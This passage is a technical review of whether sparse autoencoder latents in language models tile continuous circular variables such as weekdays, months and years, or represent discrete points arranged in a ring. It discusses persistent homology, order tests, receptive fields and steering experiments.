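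The filled-in network at a given r is a Vietoris–Rips complex. A hole that lasts over a wide range of r probably belongs to the underlying shape, while a short-lived one is probably noise. The method finds voids, like the hollow inside a sphere, as well as loops, so it can also identify some surfaces. The table applies this method to the eight shapes in the synthetic benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues.

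| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | Loops | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat disc | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, but most shapes can be identified only by combining columns. For instance, a loop could indicate a circle or a Möbius strip, which have different intrinsic dimensions.

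The method works if the points cover the manifold densely enough. Bhalla and colleagues state the condition for dictionaries whose entries are points rather than directions: every entry must lie within a small distance ε of the manifold, and every part of the manifold within ε of an entry. The required ε depends on how sharply the manifold bends and how close it comes to itself. Seven points cover even a circle only coarsely, since at radius 1 some places on it are 0.45 from the nearest point, and a curve that twists through six dimensions needs many more points.

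Loop lifetimes show that a few decoder vectors provide little evidence of a loop. In a flat ring of radius 1, the loop appears when neighbouring points connect.

- With 24 vectors, it appears at r = 0.26 and fills in at 1.73, which is 6.6 times as far.
- With 12 vectors, it appears at 0.52 and fills in at 1.73, or 3.3 times as far.
- With 7 vectors, it appears at 0.87 and fills in at 1.95, or 2.2 times as far.
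- If the clustering has missed one of the seven, the loop appears only at 1.56 and still fills in at 1.95, a factor of 1.25.

A component shared by all the vectors shrinks the ring but leaves these ratios unchanged. Three vectors cannot produce a loop, because their triangle fills in as soon as its last side appears. A void requires at least six vectors.

Restricted reconstructions supply thousands of points, but the extra points help only if they occupy different places. If they clump at the corners of a heptagon, the loop has about the same lifetime as it would with seven points. The loop is then evidence only that seven clumps surround a hole, which would also be true of seven discrete categories that the model happened to arrange in a ring.

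Reconstructions also reintroduce variation in intensity, which can stretch a ring into a cone. A cone that includes its tip has no loop, since any loop around it can shrink to a point at the tip. Weak activations near the tip can therefore keep persistent homology from detecting a ring, even when the ring is obvious on a plot. Researchers can avoid this by dropping the weak activations or dividing each point by its length.

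The test can detect a loop but doesn't show what the loop represents. Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, point out that a loop in recordings from many neurons might reflect the direction of an animal's head, its direction of movement or some unrelated source of variation. In their method, the user supplies a list of candidate angles, and the algorithm in effect adds up how much each one changes around the loop. Only an angle that completes a full turn can explain the loop. If several candidates meet this condition, the algorithm selects the one that varies least across the data.

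Grande and Meilă tested this method on synthetic data, molecular simulations and recordings of head-direction cells, not on language models. For weekdays, the candidate would be an angle that increases by a seventh of a turn each day. It completes exactly one turn if the days lie around the loop in calendar order. The method can also show that no candidate explains a loop, which would be useful for clusters that score highly without an obvious interpretation. The user still has to choose the value of r at which to examine the network, which Grande and Meilă do using domain knowledge and rules of thumb.

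### Distance along the manifold

No amount of stretching changes a manifold's loops and voids, so they can't be used to test whether equal steps in a variable correspond to equal steps along the manifold. Modell and colleagues address this question with their hypothesis that, for values z and z′ of a feature that are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity between their representations is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

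Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Identical values have a cosine of 1, so g(0) = 1, and for values a small distance d apart the cosine is close to 1 + g′(0)d². Their representations are therefore about d√(−2g′(0)) apart. Any path is a chain of such small steps, so its length along the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times its length in the variable. This factor is the same everywhere because g depends only on distance. The result applies to lengths measured along the manifold, not to straight lines between distant points, which may cut across a bend.

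This suggests two checks. One is to plot the cosine similarity of each pair of points against their squared distance in the variable and see whether similarity falls as distance increases from zero. The other is to estimate distances along the manifold and see whether they are proportional to distances in the variable. To estimate distances along the manifold, Modell and colleagues link each point to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that connects all the points, and measure the shortest path along the links.

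They applied both checks to the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, using the restricted reconstructions of the cluster that Engels and colleagues had found. A year's position along the manifold, measured from 1900, had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the year itself. This is strong evidence that the years form an open curve, although they look circular in components 3 and 4. On a closed loop, the shortest route from 1900 would lengthen until about mid-century and then shorten.

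However, the distances were not proportional to the number of years, because more recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues replaced each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation between the two kinds of distance rose to 0.99. The formula leaves little room for adjustment, but they introduced it after the ordinary scale had failed. Some scale always fits a single curve perfectly, because we can label each point by its distance along the curve, so the evidence for the order of the years is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm.

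The embeddings for dates of the year and colour names came from an OpenAI text embedding model. Dates fitted a circular calendar well, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two kinds of distance. Cosine similarity did not follow the calendar for dates far apart, which the hypothesis allows. Colours fitted the colour wheel only weakly. Both matches required keeping just the first few principal components, and the dropped components often had clear structure of their own.

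A single wrong link can make the route-based check fail. If two bends of a curve pass close to each other, a link between them creates a shortcut that makes many of the estimated distances far too small. Modell and colleagues note that one often has to remove such links by hand.

Neither check works well on a few decoder vectors. Seven weekday latents form 21 pairs, but any two days are only one, two or three steps apart around the week, so cosines can be compared at only three distances. Both checks also require a value of the variable for every point. A reconstruction takes its value from the token that produced it, but a decoder vector can be assigned a value only once we know which inputs activate its latent.

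## Testing whether neighbouring latents fire on adjacent inputs

The third premise is that latents with neighbouring decoder vectors fire on adjacent inputs. To test it, one orders the latents twice, once by the inputs they respond to and once by where their decoder vectors point.

1. Run the SAE on inputs with known values of the variable, and compute each latent's tuning curve.
2. Order the latents by the value at which their curves peak.
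3. Order them again using only the decoder vectors, by following the ring or curve from each vector to the next.
4. Check whether the two orders match. On a ring, the starting point and direction don't matter.

For the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that cosines are positive between neighbours, negative further along the curve and positive again beyond that. In the third step, ranking all the latents by their similarity to one of them can therefore place a distant latent above a nearer one.

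If one latent fires at a time and the reconstruction is accurate, the decoder vectors follow the order of the inputs in the model's representation, so the test mainly shows whether Tuesday is next to Wednesday in that representation. If several latents fire together, the order of the decoder vectors can differ from the order in the representation.

A plot showing reconstructions in calendar order is weaker evidence of tiling, because that order can appear without any tiles. Dalili and Mahdavi designed an SAE variant that switches whole groups of directions on and off instead of single decoder vectors. In Mistral 7B, the average activations for the twelve months within one such group formed a complete ring in calendar order. Showing tiling therefore requires examining the latents individually.

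### Measuring tuning curves

To measure tuning curves, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at fixed widths of 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged each latent's activation over all tokens with the same character count. This picked out the ten character-count latents from a dictionary of 10 million. Browsing text examples had earlier turned up dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, with no clear differences between them.

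These latents pass the order test convincingly. The selection used only their activations, so it did not guarantee the orderly pattern of decoder cosines. Ten items can be arranged along an open curve in about 1.8 million orders, counting each order and its reverse as one. Dictionaries of three sizes also gave very similar tuning curves.

A single variable may not separate all the latents. Gurnee and colleagues found three that fire at character counts of about 20 to 45. One fires at every line width, one fires more on long lines, and one fires more near the end of the line. Distinguishing them requires a second variable, line width.

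For a circular variable such as the day of the week, a noisy curve may not have a clear peak. A more robust method draws an arrow at each value's angle, with length equal to the latent's average activation at that value, and adds up the arrows. The direction of the sum gives the latent's position. The length of the sum, divided by the total length of the arrows, measures how concentrated the curve is. A latent that fires equally on Monday and Tuesday scores 0.90, while one that fires equally on Monday and Thursday scores 0.22 and has no meaningful single position.

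One also has to decide which inputs count as adjacent. Late Monday evening, for example, may not lie between Monday and Tuesday in the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that clock time varies mainly along the first principal component, while the second and third identify the weekday. Moving an activation around the weekday ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. If so, a latent's failure to respond to late Monday evening would not count against tiling.

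### How often a random order passes

There are n! ways to arrange n items in a row. On a ring, the n starting points and two directions all give the same cyclic order, so dividing by 2n leaves (n − 1)!/2 distinct orders. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 clusters, each with n latents in random order and one correct cyclic order.

| Items on the ring | Possible cyclic orders | Expected matches in 1,000 random clusters |
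|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 333 |
| 5 | 12 | 83 |
| 7 | 360 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.006 |
| 12 | 19,958,400 | 0.00005 |

If every cluster that Engels and colleagues formed were a randomly ordered ring of seven, about three of the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and seven or eight of the 2,700 in Mistral 7B would be in the correct order by chance. A correct weekday order found by searching thousands of clusters is therefore modest evidence.

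This calculation is too pessimistic for the weekdays, because most clusters have no natural cyclic order to match and very few contain the days of the week. But researchers' other choices can make a chance match more likely. If they can look for the ring in any of four planes, the chance rises from 1 in 360 to as much as 1 in 90. If they also accept an order with two neighbouring days swapped, the chance can reach 9%.

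However, the weekdays appeared in order in both models. If the arrangements were random and the two results independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 8,100, even with a free choice among four planes. The months are much stronger evidence on their own. After allowing for 2,700 clusters and four planes in each, the chance of a correct order is only about 1 in 1,800. These figures make a random arrangement very unlikely, but they don't explain why the model puts the items in order.

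### Recovering the order of seven neurons

Grande and Meilă compared all 360 orders in an experiment on mice. They applied CIRCOL, their method for selecting the angle that best explains a loop, to recordings of head-direction cells, neurons that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. When the list included the animal's tracked head direction, CIRCOL correctly identified it as going once round the loop.

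They then removed the tracked direction and chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle. For each of the 360 cyclic orders, they built a candidate angle from the activity of the seven cells, as if their preferred directions followed that order. A wrong order gives an angle that jumps between neighbouring points in the cloud. CIRCOL measures these jumps by the squared changes in angle between neighbouring points, weighted to correct for uneven sampling, and it selected the correct order.

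A random choice would have succeeded one time in 360, so this is good evidence that the shape of the cloud contains the order. The conditions were favourable, though, because the cloud came from a population of head-direction cells and the animal could face any direction, so there were points all the way round the loop. Weekday latents may give only seven clumps of points with nothing between them.

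Applying the same procedure to latents would also be only part of the test. If the cloud consists of restricted reconstructions and one latent fires at a time, CIRCOL would recover the order of the decoder vectors. One would still have to compare that order with the calendar, or include the calendar among the candidate angles.

### Receptive fields in synthetic data

An order test also assumes that each latent fires on only a limited part of the manifold, called its receptive field. Bhalla and colleagues measured receptive fields on synthetic data, where they knew every manifold. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, rescaled them to the same typical size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four of these 48 manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 512 latents, on two million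 such points. The limit on active latents ranged from 3 to 25.

They scored each SAE on a million new points using three measures.

- *Restricted R²* is the share of a manifold's variance that n chosen latents reconstruct. If m is the manifold's true contribution to a data point, m̂ the contribution reconstructed by the chosen latents and m̄ the average of m, then R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² ÷ Σ‖m − m̄‖². A value near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates subspace capture.
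- *Support size* is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of the points containing the manifold, after discarding each latent's weakest activations.
- *Receptive-field spread* is the average distance between the manifold points on which a latent fires, divided by the average distance between all points on the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues take the median over the latents in the support.

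The table shows what the measures would give for some ideal latents on a circle, before any activations are discarded.

| Latent | Share of the circle on which it fires | Receptive-field spread |
|---|---|---|
| One of 24 tiles that exclude one another | 4% | 0.07 |
| One of 7 tiles that exclude one another | 14% | 0.23 |
| A latent that fires on the half of the circle facing it | 50% | 0.73 |
| One of two latents that capture the circle | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

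The 10% rule for support size excludes latents that represent only a different manifold, because when one manifold is present, any other is present only 6.4% of the time. But the rule can also exclude genuine tiles. With 512 latents for 48 manifolds, each manifold gets about 11 on average. If 11 latents divided a manifold into equal tiles that didn't overlap, each would fire on about 9% of its points, which is below the cutoff, so the support size would be zero.

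Restricted R² was highest at a limit of about 4, so Bhalla and colleagues place subspace capture there. A limit of 3 is too low to give each of the four manifolds in a data point its own latent.

The peak in restricted R² at a limit of 4 active latents is hard to reconcile with subspace capture. The embedding dimensions of the eight shapes average 2.6, so the four manifolds in a data point have about 10.5 dimensions in total. A limit of 4 allows only one active latent per manifold on average, while capture generally requires several to fire together. Restricted R² may peak at this limit because, with fewer latents active, the chosen ones account for more of the reconstruction.

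The score also has an upper limit, because the manifolds are centred on the origin, these SAEs have no offset, and the activations that survive TopK are almost always positive. Under these conditions, two perpendicular latents can explain at most half the variance of a circle, and no other pair can explain more than three quarters, so a score well below 1 at n = 2 is not in itself a sign of tiling.

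The benchmark is easier than a real model in one respect. The embedding dimensions of its 48 manifolds add up to 126, so in principle each manifold could have its own directions in the 128-dimensional space. Researchers generally think language models represent far more features than they have dimensions.

### Llama 3.1 8B and the latents that fire every ten years

In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of variance explained levels off only well beyond the embedding dimension. This curve is an average over manifolds and SAEs, so it describes only the typical case. Bhalla and colleagues list 25 SAEs, 16 of which met their requirement of explaining more than 85% of the activation variance.

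We can't infer the number of tiles from where the curve levels off, because the procedure selects decoder vectors by how much of the remaining variance they explain. Suppose 24 exclusive tiles cover a circle. Once the procedure has picked two perpendicular tiles, their decoder vectors span the whole plane, so its criterion no longer favours the other 22 tiles over unrelated latents. Yet those two tiles reconstruct only about 8% of the variance, because they don't fire on most of the circle. The curve may therefore rise slowly because the procedure finds the remaining tiles late.

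Tuning curves are more direct evidence. Bhalla and colleagues plotted how each SAE's top ten latents responded to 199 prompts, each giving a different year. The latents responded smoothly over limited, overlapping ranges, as expected under tiling. But most of the SAEs also had latents that responded to the last digit of the year, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

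The simple order test fails for a latent of this kind. If it fires on years such as 1903, 1913 and 1923, its tuning curve has a peak in every decade, and its place in the order depends on small differences between the peaks. Its decoder vector may lie between those of the latents for years ending in 2 and 4, but those latents don't have a single position on the timeline either. Receptive-field spread is also misleading. The latent fires on only a tenth of the years, but they are scattered over the whole range, so if the years lay along a straight line, its spread would be about 1, the same as for a latent that fires on every year.

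The latents may still be ordered along a different variable. Twenty latents, ten for the last digit and ten for the decade, can together identify every year in a century. One can then test the digit latents on a ring, where 9 is next to 0, and the decade latents on a line. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years manifold as a helix. If each turn spans ten years, years with the same last digit line up on one side of the helix, and a latent whose direction points to that side will fire once per turn.

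The latent may simply respond to a 7 at the end of any number, whether or not it is a date. Llama 3 splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes 198 followed by 7. Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token, which in these prompts is just the final digit. Recording the latent's activations on prices or page numbers would test this explanation. The temperature prompts avoid the problem because they all end with the word "outside".

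Gould and colleagues (2023) had earlier found periodic responses to numbers outside these SAEs, in features that fire on all numbers with the same last digit. Testing only for a single peak would discard latents like these, but trying many different periods gives a random cluster more chances to pass.

### Why tiles may overlap or exclude one another

Tiles can pass or fail a test of whether neighbouring latents fire together, depending on how the SAE was trained. Consider a point halfway between two decoder vectors in a flat ring of 24. One latent leaves an error of 13% of the radius, whereas both together reconstruct the point exactly. Using both latents raises the total activation by only 1.7%, so an L1 penalty hardly discourages overlap. With the exponent of 1/2 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, using both latents raises the penalty by 43%, which favours a single latent.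 TopK only limits how many latents are active.

Neither firing together nor mutual exclusion is enough to identify a tiling, because latents that are not tiles can show either pattern. For example, latents for different dog breeds rarely fire together because a sentence usually mentions only one breed, while a latent for dogs in general fires with each of them.

The signed cohesion of Bhalla and colleagues summarises the balance between the two, with values near 1 for subspace capture, near −1 for shattering and in between for dilution. For a ring of n latents, each with positive couplings to the m nearest on either side and negative couplings to the rest, signed cohesion is

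ρ = 4m/(n − 1) − 1

ρ is positive only if each latent tends to fire with more than half of the others. On an open curve, the latents at the ends have fewer neighbours. For ten latents like those for character count, ρ would be −0.60 if only immediate neighbours had positive couplings, and −0.24 if latents two steps apart also had them.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that grouping latents by coupling strength, regardless of sign, produces clear communities under both capture and shattering. It does not under dilution, which they report for the Llama SAEs, because the couplings there are mixed.

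Signed cohesion also ignores order. It counts the positive pairs but not which latents they connect, so rearranging the latents around the ring leaves it unchanged. A more informative test checks whether the positive couplings connect latents that are next to each other in decoder order. Seven weekday latents form 21 pairs, and there are 116,280 ways to choose seven of those pairs. Seven positive couplings are therefore far less likely to match the neighbouring days exactly by chance than the latents are to fall in the correct cyclic order by chance. This test works only if neighbouring latents overlap. If every latent excludes every other, all the couplings are negative, and the order has to come from the tuning curves.

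## Weekdays and months: seven points or a continuous circle

The weekday clusters in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B meet the first three premises fairly well. The remaining premise, that no other arrangement would look the same, is harder to establish because time runs continuously through the week, yet the week has exactly seven named days.

### What the clusters contain

The gaps between neighbouring days and months are empty in GPT-2, but Engels and colleagues found that some are occupied in Mistral 7B. Tokens for "weekend" lie between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

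These extra points do not establish continuity, because a token that refers to a group of neighbouring days or months will fall between them even if the model represents each one separately. "Weekend", for example, means Saturday and Sunday together. If it activates a Saturday latent and a Sunday latent at half strength each, the reconstruction lands midway between the two days, at 0.90 of the ring's radius when the days are evenly spaced. "Winter" similarly covers several months.

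### Weekday latents in dictionaries of different sizes

In a series of SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, the smallest has one weekday latent, which fires on all seven days. The largest has ten, of which three fire on every day and seven fire on a single day each. The month latents split in a similar way. These counts show how many latents cover each day, which plots of reconstructions do not reveal.

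PCA on the decoder vectors of the single-day latents gives a plane for comparing the SAEs. The smallest SAE has only one weekday latent, which lies near the middle, and latents for the same day from different SAEs lie close together. On the synthetic circle, by contrast, the decoder vectors pointed in different directions in each training run. If the Monday latents of several SAEs nearly coincide, the activations are probably concentrated at particular points.

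Calendar years behave differently. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few latents for single years, and most of the year latents fire on ranges of years or on patterns such as the start and end of decades. PCA on the single-year latents alone orders only a few years of the twenty-first century. Adding the multi-year latents makes the angle around the plot increase with the year, and the distance from the centre increase with how specific a latent is. Latents unrelated to calendar years roughly follow the same order. For example, a latent for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before one for Donald Trump.

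The years form a timeline, which the dictionaries cover mostly with latents that each respond to a range of years, as expected under tiling. The weekdays look more like hierarchical refinement, in which seven specific latents replace one general latent.

### How separate features can form a ring

Even if the weekdays and months are discrete, word statistics are enough to explain why they form rings in calendar order, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, so every word was a feature that was either present or absent. They then trained an autoencoder to compress these records into 1,000 dimensions and reconstruct them.

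The directions the autoencoder learned for the twelve month words formed a circle. PCA on the raw records of the twelve words also gave a circle, because some months appear together more often than others in a pattern that follows the calendar. The data contained no continuous variable, and there was no feature halfway between January and February.

The circle depends on compression. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, Prieto and colleagues found a circle when the autoencoder had very few dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. So a ring of discrete features may be a way of saving space, in which related words support each other's reconstruction.

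*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the regular shape. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models. The reasoning is similar to that for the cosine matrix of an evenly spaced ring. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between adjacent months and 0 between all other pairs. After subtracting the average, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1.52, and their eigenvectors are a sine and a cosine with a period of twelve months. The first two principal components therefore place the months at the corners of a regular dodecagon.

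Karkada and colleagues also found that the geometry persists when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They prove that this robustness arises naturally if a hidden variable controls the statistics. For months, that variable could be the time of year, since words such as "snow" and "harvest" also follow the seasons. The training text may therefore reflect a continuous variable even though month names are discrete. A ring of month names would form whether or not the model represents the dates in between.

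### What would separate the two readings

Shape and order are consistent with both seven tiles and seven discrete latents, but the two interpretations imply different results for points between the days. The table is based on the assumptions that the days are evenly spaced and that a plain "Monday" corresponds to noon on Monday.

| Test | Seven tiles on a continuous circle | Seven discrete latents in a ring |
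|---|---|---|
| An input such as "Monday at 11 pm" | About 24° towards Tuesday, with both latents active | Close to Monday, with only the Monday latent active |
| Ordinary text | Points all the way round the ring | Seven clumps |
| A larger dictionary | New latents between the days | No new latents between the days |
| Moving an activation steadily around the ring | Steady change in later layers | Little change near each day, rapid change between days |

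The third test favours discrete latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries, because none of the ten weekday latents in the largest SAE covers just two neighbouring days, but this is only modest evidence. When two neighbours can fire together, seven latents already reconstruct every point on a flat circle exactly, so adding more would not reduce the error. Even when only one can fire, going from 7 to 14 latents lowers the average squared error from 6.5% to 1.7% of the squared radius, and an SAE may benefit more from using the extra latents for other features. The search for the ten latents also used prompts containing day names, so it could have missed a latent that fires mainly on phrases such as "overnight".

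### Looking for points between the days

Engels and colleagues ran the first continuity test on layer 30 of Mistral 7B. They used PCA on the activations for the seven day names to find the plane of the ring. They then projected activations for phrases combining "very early" or "very late" with each day into that plane. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues concluded that the model can map intermediate times to the expected places on the circle.

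The test did not involve an SAE, and it used layer 30, far from layer 8, where the weekday cluster was found. It also lacked a comparison with phrases unrelated to time. *Spokes, not a Ring* adds this comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B and prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Early times again moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by no more than 6.3°. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, so if time of day moved activations evenly around the ring, it would shift them by about 25° in each direction.

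The model represents the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lies outside the plane of the ring. Moving an activation around the ring hardly changes the predicted hour. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", an equally large move along the difference between "late" and "early", with the component along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The small shifts in the plane are therefore weak evidence that weekday latents tile continuous time.

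Uncertainty could also fill the gaps. If a sentence leaves it unclear whether a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday, the model's activation might fall between the two days. *Spokes, not a Ring* tests this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly they favour one day. As the sentences became more balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. At an even split, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than for definite sentences.

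This result is clearest for days two or three steps apart, whose activations form two separate clusters. Uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday, for example, is not represented as Tuesday. The clusters for neighbouring days are too close together to separate cleanly, but those are the pairs for which a continuous ring predicts points in the gap.

Ordinary text is the most relevant evidence for SAEs because they learn from it. If no natural activations lie between Monday and Tuesday, an SAE has nothing to tile there. *Spokes, not a Ring* collected 49,678 web excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and examined layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. At first the gaps between days looked full, because the typical scatter within a day was 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

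Most of this scatter came from the context. For each excerpt, the experiment swapped the final weekday for each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes a shift that affects all seven days equally, but not a rotation, because turning a ring about its centre leaves the average unchanged. If a mention of the evening moved every day slightly around the ring, that movement would remain after the subtraction. But the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the points formed seven distinct clumps.

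Few 16-token excerpts are likely to specify an exact time, so the clumps do not rule out that the model could use the gaps, but they do show that the gaps are mostly empty in the kind of text SAEs train on. The experiment covers only weekdays. Months have more natural intermediate values, since "30 January" is a more common phrase than "Monday at 11 pm", and the month latents that Peng and colleagues studied did reproduce structure across all 366 dates. It is still unknown whether dates fill the gaps in the GPT-2 and Mistral month rings.

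### Receptive fields in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues mapped which weekday latents respond to which parts of the three-dimensional space that best contains the weekday activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled points in this space, ran the SAEs on them, and coloured each point by its most active latent. They sized the points by reconstruction error, as a guide to where real activations are likely to lie.

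The maps show latents that are selective for each day, which Bhalla and colleagues take as evidence of tiling. TopK SAEs divide the space by angle into wedges that spread out from the centre, while SAEs with an L1 penalty have flat boundaries.

The maps show that the SAEs do not rely on two latents that serve all seven days equally. They are less informative about continuity, because seven discrete latents would produce a similar map. Colouring every point by its most active latent divides the whole space into regions, including places where no real activation lies. It also hides the overlap between latents, because a point gets the same colour whether the second most active latent is nearly as active or inactive.

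The 420 weekday prompts combine the days with different times, so they could support a stronger test. One could plot the activations of the Monday and Tuesday latents against the hour and see whether one falls as the other rises. If both curves are flat within each day, the latents divide the week into seven categories.

### Uneven spacing in Gemma 2 2B

Cross-layer transcoders are similar to SAEs, but their latents read from one layer and write to several later ones. On weekday arithmetic questions, the transcoder latents at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B also arrange the seven answers in a ring. The following table gives the shortest and longest of the seven arcs between neighbouring days, as a percentage of the whole loop. If the days were equally spaced, every arc would be 14.3%.

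| Where the ring lies | Shortest arc | Longest arc |
|---|---|---|
| Model activations | 4.6% | 25.4% |
| Transcoder latents | 8.8% | 28.0% |
| Output probabilities | 9.7% | 18.2% |

Once the average is subtracted, all pairs of neighbouring days have positive cosine similarity in the space of transcoder latents, and all other pairs have negative cosine similarity. Seven points evenly spaced around a circle have the same pattern of signs. The days therefore very clearly follow the order of the week, although they are unevenly spaced.

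Uneven spacing does not fit a ring that represents time at a constant rate, because every day lasts equally long. But it does not rule out a continuous ring, since a model may stretch some parts of a variable, as GPT-2 appears to do with recent years. Discrete features need not be equally spaced either. The measurements also describe the latents' activations, and the decoder vectors could be arranged differently. If the activations come from multiplying by the encoder matrix without setting negative values to zero, a ring in the model will usually appear in the latents too, however they divide it.

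### Replacing the day on the circle

A ring in the activations might not affect what the model does. GPT-2 has clear weekday and month rings, yet Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 month problems, about as many as expected from guessing. Mistral 7B solved 31 weekday and 125 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143, so the researchers used these two larger models to test whether the ring affects the answer.

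1. They reduced the activations at the day token to their top five principal components and trained a circular probe. This is a linear map that sends day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). For months, 12 replaces 7.
2. For each problem, they moved the activation to the point on the circle that belongs to a different day or month.
3. They replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all problems, so that the rest of the activation could not reveal the original day.

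With six other days and eleven other months, this gave 294 interventions on weekday problems and 1,584 on month problems. The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day. A logit is the number a model assigns to each possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities, so a negative score means the model now assigns the new answer a higher probability than the original.

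In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation, and usually a larger effect than replacing the top five principal components. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt. This is good evidence that two dimensions carry most of the information about the day that the models use.

Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in Mistral 7B using the plane from SAE clustering. At layer 8, where they had trained the SAE, this plane scored −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for the probe trained on the activations. The SAE plane transferred much better to other layers. When they applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the SAE version scored −2.32, while the activation-trained probe scored 0.03, meaning it had almost no effect.

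One possible explanation is that the ordinary probe was trained on only 49 prompts and relied partly on details specific to layer 8, whereas the SAE was trained on over a billion tokens. Either way, the clustering found a plane that the model uses. But the intervention acts on the whole plane, so the score does not depend on how the latents divide the plane.

In another experiment, Engels and colleagues moved the layer 5 activation in Mistral 7B to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. This does not settle whether the angle is continuous. The answer has to be one of seven days, so the plane would divide into sectors whether the model used a continuous angle or seven discrete states.

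### Smooth steering and stepped responses

In later experiments, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B in a straight line from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and asked the model what day it was. The probabilities changed smoothly, but two discrete states can also produce a smooth change. Suppose the logit of Thursday minus that of Wednesday rises steadily from −4 to 4. The probability of Thursday, relative to Wednesday, is then 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint and 88% at three quarters, even if no real input ever lies between the two days.

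In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the layer 28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer to weekday and month problems, then drew a smooth curve through the averages to trace the ring. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model favour Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way, whereas steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

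They also compared distances along the activation curve with distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations gave lower correlations, 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations shapes the model's behaviour.

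These results depend on the order of the days more than on anything between them. The curve passes through the average for every day by construction, so a path from Monday to Thursday has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Two loops with the same order will have correlated distances even if their arcs differ. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between the activations and the output probabilities is 0.83 for the distances between all 21 pairs of days, but only 0.47 for the lengths of the seven arcs.

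How smoothly the output changes also depends on the layer being steered. *Spokes, not a Ring* steered around the ring at layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Steering the day token at layer 2 gave the same result with Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts. After layer 28, few layers remain to amplify or suppress a change, so the output follows the activation more directly.

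To measure the steps, the experiment made small changes to the activation at layer 2 and compared their effect on a much later layer when the activation was between two days and when it was at one of them. Changes along the ring had 3.7 times as large an effect between days as at a day in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so the pattern is much weaker away from the ring, and absent there in GPT-2 XL.

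A continuous representation could also produce steps if later layers round each position to the nearest day before naming it. To limit this effect, the main experiment used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which are unlikely to be followed by a weekday. Excluding the weekday tokens from the output weakened the pattern but did not remove it, so rounding is probably not the whole explanation. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* cautions that nobody fully understands why low-sensitivity regions form or whether they reliably mark natural activations.

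### What the model uses the circle for

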